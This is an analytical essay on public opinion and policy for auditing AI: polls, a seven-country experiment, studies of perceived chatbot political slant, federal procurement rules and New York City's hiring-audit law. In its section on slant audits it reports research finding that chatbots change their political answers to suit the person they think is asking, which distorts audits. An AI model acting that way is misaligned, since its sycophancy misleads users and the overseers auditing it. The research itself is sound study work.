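Gallup asked separately about testing by the government and testing by outside experts, which the University of Maryland surveys had combined. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 72% of US adults thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company. Respondents could evidently give more than one answer, and many must have wanted outside tests as well as a company's own. Far fewer (16%) would let each company write its own rules.

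Other polls put experts first too. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 48% of Americans named independent experts among the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 71% trusted independent experts to govern AI. Fathom is a non-profit that wants third-party experts to have a formal role in oversight, but Gallup found a similar result, so Fathom's views are unlikely to explain the number.

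There is no such leader in Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, which doesn't report a figure for independent experts. The most popular choice for monitoring AI safety was a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, with 23%, and 20% weren't sure. (Just Capital attributes these figures to daily AI users, but they evidently describe all adults, since its overall figure for an industry coalition is the same 18%.)

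| Poll | Question | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test AI before release | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Fathom, spring 2026 | Whom they trust to govern AI | 71% | 51% (federal agencies) | 61% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Whom they most trust to regulate AI, up to three choices | 48% | 33% (new agency) | 21% |
| Just Capital, August 2026 | Who should monitor AI safety | Not reported | 23% (new agency) | 18% (industry coalition) |

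The polls disagree about whether companies or the government come second. Fathom's 61% for technology companies is surprising, given that 74% of respondents in the September Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) also reports distrust of large technology companies in both parties. The wording of the questions may matter, since people may think of familiar phone makers when asked about "tech companies" and of a few very rich men when asked about "leaders of AI companies". But Fathom's order isn't a fluke, because GovAI (2019) found as early as January 2019 that Americans trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage AI.

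The phrase "independent experts" is also flattering. It describes people without mentioning an employer, budget or party, while respondents can hold the past records of the government and the companies against them. A real auditor would need an employer and a budget, and it might lose some of its appeal once people knew who employed and funded it.

Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance* describes a British study in which members of the public discussed assurance, meaning checks that a system is safe and works as it should. Participants thought that the organisation doing the checking mattered as much as the process. They wanted an independent body with technical expertise, and wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. In an American survey experiment with 3,002 people, respondents thought better of companies that had audits, but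 they too valued self-audits less than external ones.

A government auditor does much better when it has no rivals in the question. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) in October, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute found 68% support for a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release, including 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats, according to Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

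The 74% is more than twice the share who picked a new federal agency in Navigator's poll that same month. The word "bipartisan" probably raised support by easing the worry that the other party would run the agency. But most of the difference likely comes from the question format, because most Americans seem to find a government agency acceptable while relatively few prefer it to the alternatives.

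### A choice experiment in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal for regulating AI combined three features:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
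- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

Lundgren and Tallberg report marginal means, which are the shares of proposals with a given feature that people chose, averaged over the other features. People had to choose one proposal from each pair, so a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. Proposals aimed at safety had a marginal mean of about 56% and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap between government (51.4%) and technology firms (48.6%) was about a quarter as large.

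The 56% is not the share of people who prefer safety. In three-sevenths of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so people couldn't express a preference between safety and innovation, and these pairs pull the marginal mean towards 50%. Removing them shows how often safety won when it was up against innovation:

$$0.50 + \frac{0.563 - 0.50}{4/7} \approx 0.61$$

The same calculation for government against technology firms gives about 52.5%, which isn't far from a coin toss.

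| Country | Preference for safety over innovation (points) | Preference for government over firms (points) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.3 (not significant) | 10.5 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| India | 3.0 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) |

China accounts for about half of the overall preference for government. Across the other six countries, the gap averages only 1.6 points, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private authority where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Some Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to tell a pollster that they would rather have companies in charge than the state.

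The preference for government also depended on what the AI was used for. It was 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare, but there was no clear preference in the workplace. Hiring software is a workplace use, so support for auditing it evidently doesn't have to come from a belief that the government should be in charge.

The preference for government was 4 points stronger in the second set of pairs people saw, and 3 points stronger in the third, than in the first. Together with the overall gap, this implies a preference of only about half a point in the first set. People may have worked out their views as they answered, but the initial preference was so weak that they probably didn't hold it before the survey.

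The ratings suggest that people would accept either government or technology firms. Replacing government with firms lowered the average rating by just 0.07 points on the seven-point scale. Even the least popular combination, national rules that firms develop to promote innovation, had a predicted rating of about 4.5, above the neutral 4.

About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them barely changed the results. A bigger problem for studying audits is that this feature covered who develops the rules, not who checks compliance. Someone could want the government to write the rules and a private laboratory to do the testing, much as Germany does with car inspections. Respondents also couldn't choose an independent body.

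### Who supports regulation in the first place

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked respondents, before the experiment, how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.3 out of 7. A regression, which estimates how each characteristic goes with support when the others are held constant, gave these results:

| Comparison | Difference in support (points out of 7) |
|---|---|
| Sees AI mainly as a risk, not an opportunity | +0.63 |
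| Answered all three factual questions about AI correctly | +0.26 |
| High education, not low | +0.66 |
| Aged 65 or over, not 18–34 | +0.60 |
| High trust in technology firms, not low | +0.13 (not significant) |
| High trust in government, not low | +0.12 (not significant) |

Political ideology made no significant difference either. All the characteristics together, including the respondent's country, explained about 15% of the variation in support.

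People who distrust technology firms were no more supportive of regulation than others, which is evidence against the idea that distrust of companies makes people both call AI unfair and want it audited. The regression holds perceived risk constant, so it could miss an effect of distrust that works by making AI seem risky. But the simple correlation between trust in technology firms and support for regulation was also close to zero (0.04). The question was about regulation in general, so distrust could still matter for audits in particular.

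Gallup's poll allows a similar check on perceived fairness. Vigers and Lall report that 31% of Americans trust AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions. The share was 30% among people who would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 56% among those who would put speed first. That looks like a strong link, but only 9% of the public would put speed first. Turning the percentages around, with 80% of the public in favour of keeping the rules, gives:

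$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.30}{0.31} \approx 77\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.80 \times 0.70}{0.69} \approx 81\%$$

About 77% of people who trust AI to be fair would keep the rules, compared with about 81% of everyone else. As in the German survey on face recognition, people who doubt that AI is fair are only slightly more likely to want it checked.

Trust does seem to affect *whom* people want in charge. In the seven-country experiment, the preference for government authority was stronger among people with high trust in their government than among those with low trust, and weaker among people with high trust in technology firms. Respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job favoured government by about 9 points more than respondents with none of these. Lawmakers and their advisers mostly belong to this group, so they may overestimate how much other people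 want government control.

### Trust in institutions to run advanced AI

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults through RAND's nationally representative panel in March and April 2025 and offered them a wider choice. When asked how important it is that a responsible body monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% answered 6 or more out of 10, and 48% answered 10.

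Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", followed by multinational partnerships and public-private partnerships. More than half of the people who chose a specific arrangement picked one of these two kinds of partnership. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents surely chose it because they wouldn't trust anyone on the list with very powerful AI. In Navigator's poll, 17% trusted none of the listed bodies to regulate AI.

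People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership as the auditor. Each extra point of importance raised the odds of choosing one over "none of the above" by about 23%, raised the odds for the US government by 12%, and lowered the odds for private firms by 9%. People who worried about China leading in AI tended to choose the US government and private firms instead.

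However, someone might be happy for a partnership of governments and companies to run advanced AI and still want an outsider to audit it. The results are therefore better evidence of which institutions people trust than of which auditor they want. They suggest that many Americans would rather spread control over AI than give it all to one government or company.

### Who pays, what gets published and who can stop a release

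None of these polls mentioned who would pay the auditor. Researchers objected to pymetrics funding its own audit, but their objection doesn't show that the general public would mind. The British participants distrusted checks by a developer with a profit motive, and the same reasoning would apply to a consultancy whose income depends on the developer. But people might not make that connection unless someone pointed it out.

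How auditors are paid probably affects the quality of their audits, whether or not the public notices. Raji and colleagues conclude from other industries that having a regulator choose the auditor, or a central fund pay, is better than having companies pick and pay their own. They describe a trial in which auditors paid from a common pool produced more accurate audits.

The closest experiment on publishing audit results is about elections. In the working paper *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) asked 2,000 Americans about hypothetical audits of vote counts. They varied the auditor, the scale of the audit, the number of errors, how officials announced the results, the office and the winning party. Who did the audit and how the public heard about it affected confidence more than the number of errors did, unless the errors were exceptionally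 large.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to publish audit results, but it may not apply to AI audits. An election audit nearly always confirms the winner, which gives voters a good reason to overlook a few miscounted ballots. An audit that finds a hiring program rejecting too many Black applicants offers no similar reassurance. In the Mechanical Turk experiment on error rates, publishing more about an algorithm seemed to lower its perceived fairness when the results were bad.

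*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), a review of AI auditing, gives secrecy as one reason outsiders doubt internal audits. For the British participants, however, knowing how someone had checked a product was neither always necessary nor sufficient for trusting it.

Surveys show strong support for checks before release, but there is less evidence that people want an auditor to have a veto. In Just Capital's survey, 72% overall and 78% of daily AI users favoured pausing or slowing AI development so that each release could be evaluated more carefully. This doesn't show what they think should happen if a model does badly. The AI Policy Institute's phrase "formal review process" is equally vague about whether the government could refuse permission.

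People are more divided when the choice is between checks before release and checks afterwards. Fathom found that 86% of respondents considered trust and verification important even if they slow innovation. But on child safety, respondents split between requiring verification before launch and faster release with continued monitoring. Some may believe that monitoring works well enough. Indifference probably doesn't explain the split, since child safety was the public's top priority in the same survey.

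### The case for each kind of auditor

People can want the government to audit AI companies even if they distrust both. Judging by the Maryland and Pew Research Center figures for February 2026, at least half of Democrats supported government audits while having little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

Auditors that companies hire can draw on private expertise, and Brundage and colleagues favour private third-party auditors over direct government audits. But these auditors have to keep their clients happy. Raji and colleagues warn of non-disclosure agreements, financial conflicts and competition for business. They propose an oversight board like the one that supervises the auditors of US listed companies. The board could make companies change auditors regularly, punish auditors who break the rules, and stop them from selling other services to the companies they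 audit.

The public's view of audits by consultancies that AI companies pay is largely unknown, because pollsters have asked about companies and about independent experts, and these consultancies share features of both. If a poll described this arrangement as a company choosing its own inspector, I would expect support to be well below 72%.

A public agency doesn't depend on AI companies for business, and a law can give it the power to demand records or stop a release. The evidence of broad acceptance is also clearest for a public agency, based on the Harvard CAPS/Harris result and the Maryland group's 2026 survey, in which 80% supported a new AI agency. But its legitimacy may be less stable, because confidence in the government as a regulator changes with the party in power. A bipartisan board might reduce this problem, though a law can't guarantee that people will see it as bipartisan.

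Independent non-profits come closest to what people say they want. Fathom found that experts and non-profits were the most trusted to ensure safeguards on AI, but noted that they have the least institutional power. A non-profit can test a public chatbot without permission, but it can't make an employer hand over its hiring records. It also needs money, and donations from AI companies would raise the same doubts as an audit fee, while government funding could make it look state-controlled. A central fund that companies must pay into would avoid some of these doubts, provided the companies have no say in who receives the money.

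The remaining option is to involve the people whom a system affects. *Beyond Bias Detection*, a study of non-experts as auditors of public-sector AI, argues that citizens bring knowledge of local needs and expectations of fairness that experts may lack, and that their participation can make institutions more legitimate.

Americans like the general idea of having a say in AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters in both parties think the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. However, few people would choose billionaires in a question like that, and the poll was for a group founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. In Fathom's survey, 53% preferred shared decision-making, while 35% preferred to leave decisions to companies. But only 43% considered community input in AI decisions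 very important, compared with 90% for children's safety.

A panel of affected people would also struggle with the technical side of an audit. The British participants wanted whoever did the checking to have technical expertise. They found fairness much harder to understand than safety or security, and they questioned whether checking AI for fairness was important and how anyone could do it in practice.

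Still, some of the hardest questions in a bias audit aren't technical. An expert can calculate how often a program selects qualified women and qualified men, but has no special authority to decide who counts as qualified or how large a gap is acceptable. Affected people could help set the standard, which would require much less technical knowledge than doing the whole audit, and leave the measurement to specialists.

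## Which biases Democrats and Republicans want audits to find

Majorities of both parties support auditing AI for bias, but Americans use the word both for AI that treats people worse because of their race, sex or disability and for chatbots that favour one side in politics. Most Republicans support audits for discrimination, though somewhat fewer than Democrats do. Members of both parties think most chatbots lean left, but pollsters do not seem to have asked them whether they want audits for political slant.

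### Discrimination and political slant

People who worry about discrimination usually look first at decisions that affect someone's life. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) mentions systems that lead to wrongful arrests or wrongly end benefits. An auditor with this concern compares how a system treats different groups, for example by using the impact ratio in hiring.

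People who worry about slant look first at what a chatbot tells its users. In his July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump blamed "ideological biases or social agendas" for making AI less accurate. One of his examples was a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its pictures. At the signing, he said Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). An auditor looking for slant reads the chatbot's answers and the instructions its developer gave it.

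The two concerns overlap. The order's main target is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and its definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex. Its complaints include a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races, which is unequal treatment in the ordinary sense.

But the same definition also covers "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and here the two concerns can conflict. In the GLEaN study, Stable Diffusion XL drew mostly men as doctors. If the developer trained the model to draw more women, an auditor looking for stereotypes would see an improvement, while an auditor applying the order might see a new bias. The developer could defend the change as accuracy if real doctors include more women than the pictures did, but not if it went further than that. (The order is about language models,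 but the government's guidance extends it to image tools where practicable.)

Brookings describes Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's views as opposites. Biden's policy stressed accountability for unlawful discrimination, while Trump called Biden's focus on equity a toxic ideology.

Some Democrats worry about slant too. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reports that the order made them fear AI would start tilting to the right. Hickok's organisation and other advocacy groups have used the order against Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, telling the government that it was neither objective nor neutral. They cited its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of Holocaust deniers' talking points.

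### What the polls leave out

Some poll questions are broad enough that people worried about either political bias or discrimination could say yes. YouGov asked about audits for "bias and discrimination", and the University of Maryland surveys described audits that test for "unintended bias". A Republican who thinks ChatGPT is left-wing could agree with both without thinking of hiring software.

This ambiguity can't explain most Republican support, however. The Leadership Conference's poll named race, gender and disability, and a large majority of Republicans still favoured proof of non-discrimination. But its questions were about jobs, loans and housing. Someone could want a lender's software to treat Black and white applicants equally without wanting audits of how often a chatbot portrays doctors as women.

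There is no comparable evidence on slant, and the closest poll measured trust. In The Center Square Voters' Voice Poll from June 2026, 39% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats trusted AI "a great deal" for information on politics and current events, even though Republicans see more left-wing slant in chatbots than Democrats do. If perceived slant has little effect on trust, it may also have little effect on support for audits.

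A pollster could cheaply collect the missing data by asking a random half of the sample about audits for discrimination and the other half about audits for political slant. Both questions should name the same auditor and penalty. Democrats' answers about slant would probably depend a lot on who conducts the audit, since most of them doubt the government's ability to regulate AI.

### How 10,007 Americans judged chatbots' politics

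The best evidence on perceived slant comes from a 2025 study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford. They wrote 30 questions that people might ask a chatbot, such as whether the United States should keep the death penalty, put them to 24 models from eight companies, and had members of the public judge the answers. Earlier researchers had mostly given chatbots political quizzes, which few users do.

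Respondents compared pairs of anonymous answers, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer explains that they said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then which way the bias went. The 10,007 respondents made 180,126 judgments, or 18 each.

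Hiding the models' names was sensible, because people might otherwise have judged Grok by their opinion of Musk. Seeing two answers side by side also makes omissions easier to notice. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, while a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides. People who saw only the Alibaba answer might have thought it was a reasonable summary.

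*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's had the second largest, despite Elon Musk's promises of neutrality.

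Harrison also reports that the models from Google and DeepSeek, another Chinese company, were on average indistinguishable from neutral. That is hard to reconcile with the result for Democrats, since at least one of these two companies must be among the seven. People presumably saw only a very small slant in those models.

Perceived slant differed between models. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, where negative numbers mean a slant towards Democrats. People saw that slant on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, with six topics slanted towards Democrats, three towards Republicans and 21 towards neither. Fox Business doesn't explain the scale, but if each judgment counts as −1 for a left slant, 0 for none and +1 for a right slant, then "left" judgments of o3 outnumbered "right" ones by 17 in every 100 judgments. In that case, many individual judgments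 must have been "neither" or "right", even though the slant was very consistent across topics.

The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Respondents saw less slant in them, especially if they were Republicans, and thought they were better. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. This is stronger evidence than the certificate experiments offer, because the product changed and people noticed without a label.

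A company could therefore reduce perceived slant with a line or two of instructions, but an automated audit might not detect the improvement, because the models were poor at predicting which answers people would find slanted. For the same reason, the researchers couldn't replace their respondents with AI.

Perceived slant doesn't show that an answer is wrong. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose topics on which people disagree about values, and they argue that respondents weren't just mistaking unwelcome facts for slant, since Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many topics. Their method would be riskier on factual questions. An audit shouldn't reward answers like the one Gemini gave in February 2024, when it declined to say whether Musk's posting of memes or Hitler had harmed society more.

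Grimmer doesn't think the findings justify a mandate. He told Fox Business that it was far too early to say what regulation of slant would look like, and that such regulation could stifle a young industry.

### Tests of newer models

The researchers later repeated the exercise with the major models available by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that respondents now saw Grok as the most left-leaning, and that Gemini was the only major model they didn't consider noticeably left-leaning. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models for which Hall compares the parties.

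Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that respondents had judged unslanted. Each party liked answers slanted its own way more than the other party did, but less than unslanted ones. Cause and effect are unclear, since people may call an answer unslanted because they like it. The experiment with neutral instructions doesn't have this problem, and it also suggests that people prefer unslanted answers.

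AI companies also audit their own models for slant. OpenAI's researchers reported that GPT-5 had 30% less political bias than earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Hall considers such studies serious work, but objects that the companies use their own models as judges and that the public is unlikely to trust a company's evaluation of itself.

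As a partial remedy, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade some of the answers that Anthropic's own model had graded. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models' grades differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for even-handedness when one of the answers sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked.

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the study's questions to newer models. It limited answers to 30 words, and a reporter sorted them by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7%. Arya, a model from the right-wing social media site Gab, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

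It is hard to present both sides of an argument in thirty words. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on two of the models and removed the test's restrictions one at a time.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
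| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 16% | 0% |

The last step removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. The author kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. Judging by the number of answers, this left 19 of the 30 questions. The rule is reasonable, because refusing to argue for conquest is little evidence of left-wing bias, but the 30% threshold is a judgment call.

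An answer can also mention both sides and still favor one. Using stricter criteria, the author still found at least some preference for the left in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions, compared with 30% of Claude's. Other AI models did most of this scoring, with some checks by hand, so Hall's doubts about AI judges apply here too.

### Why a slant audit depends on who asks

A chatbot may also change its answers to suit the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models in April 2026 with multiple-choice questions from three well-known surveys and quizzes. For the main test, they used the 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most and checked whether each model's answers were closer to Democrats' or Republicans'.

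They asked every question several times, changing only an opening phrase such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". In a separate test with 30 of the questions, they had the models guess which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

| Who is asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) | How often models guessed that the person wanted the Democratic answer |
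|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

All six models were closer to Democrats when the user's politics were unknown and closer to Republicans when a conservative was asking. Auditors therefore can't measure a fixed political position by asking each question once, in one way.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the usual way of asking models questions already hints that the questioner leans left. When they had the models describe who was probably asking, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their answers. Telling the models that the questioner was an academic auditor barely changed the results.

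This explanation is plausible but probably doesn't account for all of the left lean. The researchers also introduced the questioner as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American". The retiree and the ordinary American got answers slightly further to the right, but the shift was less than a tenth as large as for a conservative Republican. People who don't reveal their politics would therefore probably still get left-leaning answers to these questions.

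By one of the paper's measures, the models moved about eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive. Part of this is because the models started on the left and had much less room to move further left. The models may also have treated the opening phrase as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel think this contributed but wasn't the only cause, partly because the models predicted that the Democratic answer would be welcome even without such an instruction.

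The evidence also includes the finding that models that started further to the left moved further to the right. This finding is weaker than it looks because there are only six models, and each model's starting position is used to calculate how far it moved, which tends to produce such a correlation anyway.

A model that gave every Democrat Democratic answers and every Republican Republican ones would look balanced when its answers were averaged over equal numbers of both. Many users might call it fair, even though none of them would have received a neutral answer. An auditor would have to decide whether such a model passes. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend reporting results for several kinds of questioner, which would at least reveal the problem.

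The choice of quiz matters too. Of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, Törnberg and Schimmel classify 36 as right-wing and 20 as left-wing. A model that simply agreed with everything would score as right-wing:

$$\frac{36 - 20}{62} \approx +0.26$$

Each agreement counts as one point on this quiz, so a model's tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, known as acquiescence, can skew its score. The models scored well to the left despite this imbalance, which strengthens the finding.

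Some models get no score because they refuse to answer. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined. An auditor could treat these refusals as neutral, but OpenAI's method in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts refusing a political question without a valid reason as a form of bias.

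Published audits disagree, which isn't surprising given all these choices. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites some audits that put Grok among the left-leaning majority of models and one that found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight.

Audits of hiring software also involve contested choices, such as who counts as qualified. But the auditor can at least count how many women and men got an interview, and the software's decisions don't depend on the auditor's politics.

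### What the federal government has done

Under Biden, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, focused on harm to the public. Its 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, told agencies to manage AI's risks to people's rights and safety. Trump's OMB changed much of that emphasis, but its April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, still calls for strong civil rights safeguards. The Trump administration also plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Some states have passed their own laws against discrimination by AI.

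The July 2025 order addresses slant only in the language models that federal agencies buy, which must follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model gives accurate answers and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and that developers don't deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company that breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

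The order gave OMB 120 days to write guidance, and OMB took three weeks longer. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request four things from a company:

- its policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary of how the model works, its risks and its test results
- help for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

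An agency may also choose to ask for the results of the company's own bias tests, such as tests on pairs of opposing political prompts. The memo requires no outside auditor and sets no limit on slant, so it is mostly a disclosure rule and falls well short of an audit mandate.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memo as in force from that date and due to expire on 11 December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

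Two weeks after the deadline, Hickok argued that the rules were too weak to achieve their aim. Companies could evaluate themselves, and users' complaints would usually go to them rather than to the government. Agencies had to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the large AI developers already had contracts. xAI, for example, had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency. Hickok wrote that the government had not acted on the complaint about Grok and was expanding its use of the model.

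Grok would be an awkward first case for an agency that wanted to enforce the order. Advocacy groups have accused it of spreading far-right conspiracy theories, while Hall's respondents rated it the most left-leaning of the major models. Both may be right, since a chatbot can favour higher taxes in one answer and repeat a conspiracy theory in another. Neither an average slant score nor a search for the worst answers would reveal both biases.

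## What happened to audit requirements once they were adopted

Lawmakers have dropped, postponed or weakened most of the AI audit requirements they have written. New York City's bias-audit law has remained in force since 2023, but few employers visibly comply with it. The main exception is the European Union's yearly audit of very large online platforms, which covers a short list of named services and is backed by heavy fines. A run of AI incidents in 2026 pushed American politicians towards stricter rules, but there is little sign that AI regulation decided many votes in the November midterm elections.

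| Rule | What someone must check | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion tools, for race and sex bias, every year | Independent auditor that the employer hires | $1,500 per violation | In force since July 2023 |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | AI used in decisions such as jobs and loans, for risk of discrimination | The company using it, or a contractor | $20,000 per violation | Repealed in May 2026, before it took effect |
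| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Compliance with rules on data, accuracy and human oversight | Mostly the developer itself | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms' compliance with the Act, every year | Independent auditor that the platform hires | 6% of turnover | In force |
| California, SB 53 | No outside audit required | – | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
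| New York State, RAISE Act | No outside audit required | – | $3 million for a repeat violation | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | "Model safety" at six AI companies | External auditor that the company hires | None | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December |

### New York City's law and the employers who ignore it

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. Employers must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit, which must include impact ratios for different groups, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor one and keep using the tool. Early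 news coverage nevertheless described the law as making companies prove that their software isn't sexist or racist.

Most employers publish none of the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

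This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human. An employer whose recruiters have the last word can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing report could mean either a violation or an exempt employer. The true compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 were covered. If it was one in ten, then:

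$$\frac{18}{391 \times 0.1} \approx 46\%$$

If half were covered, the rate was only about 9%. Nobody outside these companies, including the agency, can tell which figure is closer to the true rate.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the agency's work in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the agency had found one. If all 17 were real, the agency was catching about 6% of violations at companies it had already chosen to examine. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their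 use of AI nor posted an audit, so an employer that does neither is less likely to be caught than one that posts a late or incomplete audit.

Larger fines alone wouldn't fix this, because the main problem is that employers are unlikely to get caught. The maximum fine is $1,500, but each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of it could already cost an employer more than $500,000.

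The law leaves much of the work of detecting violations to job applicants. They can complain to the city, but many don't know that software has screened them. Researchers from Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and Consumer Reports studied how applicants experience the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

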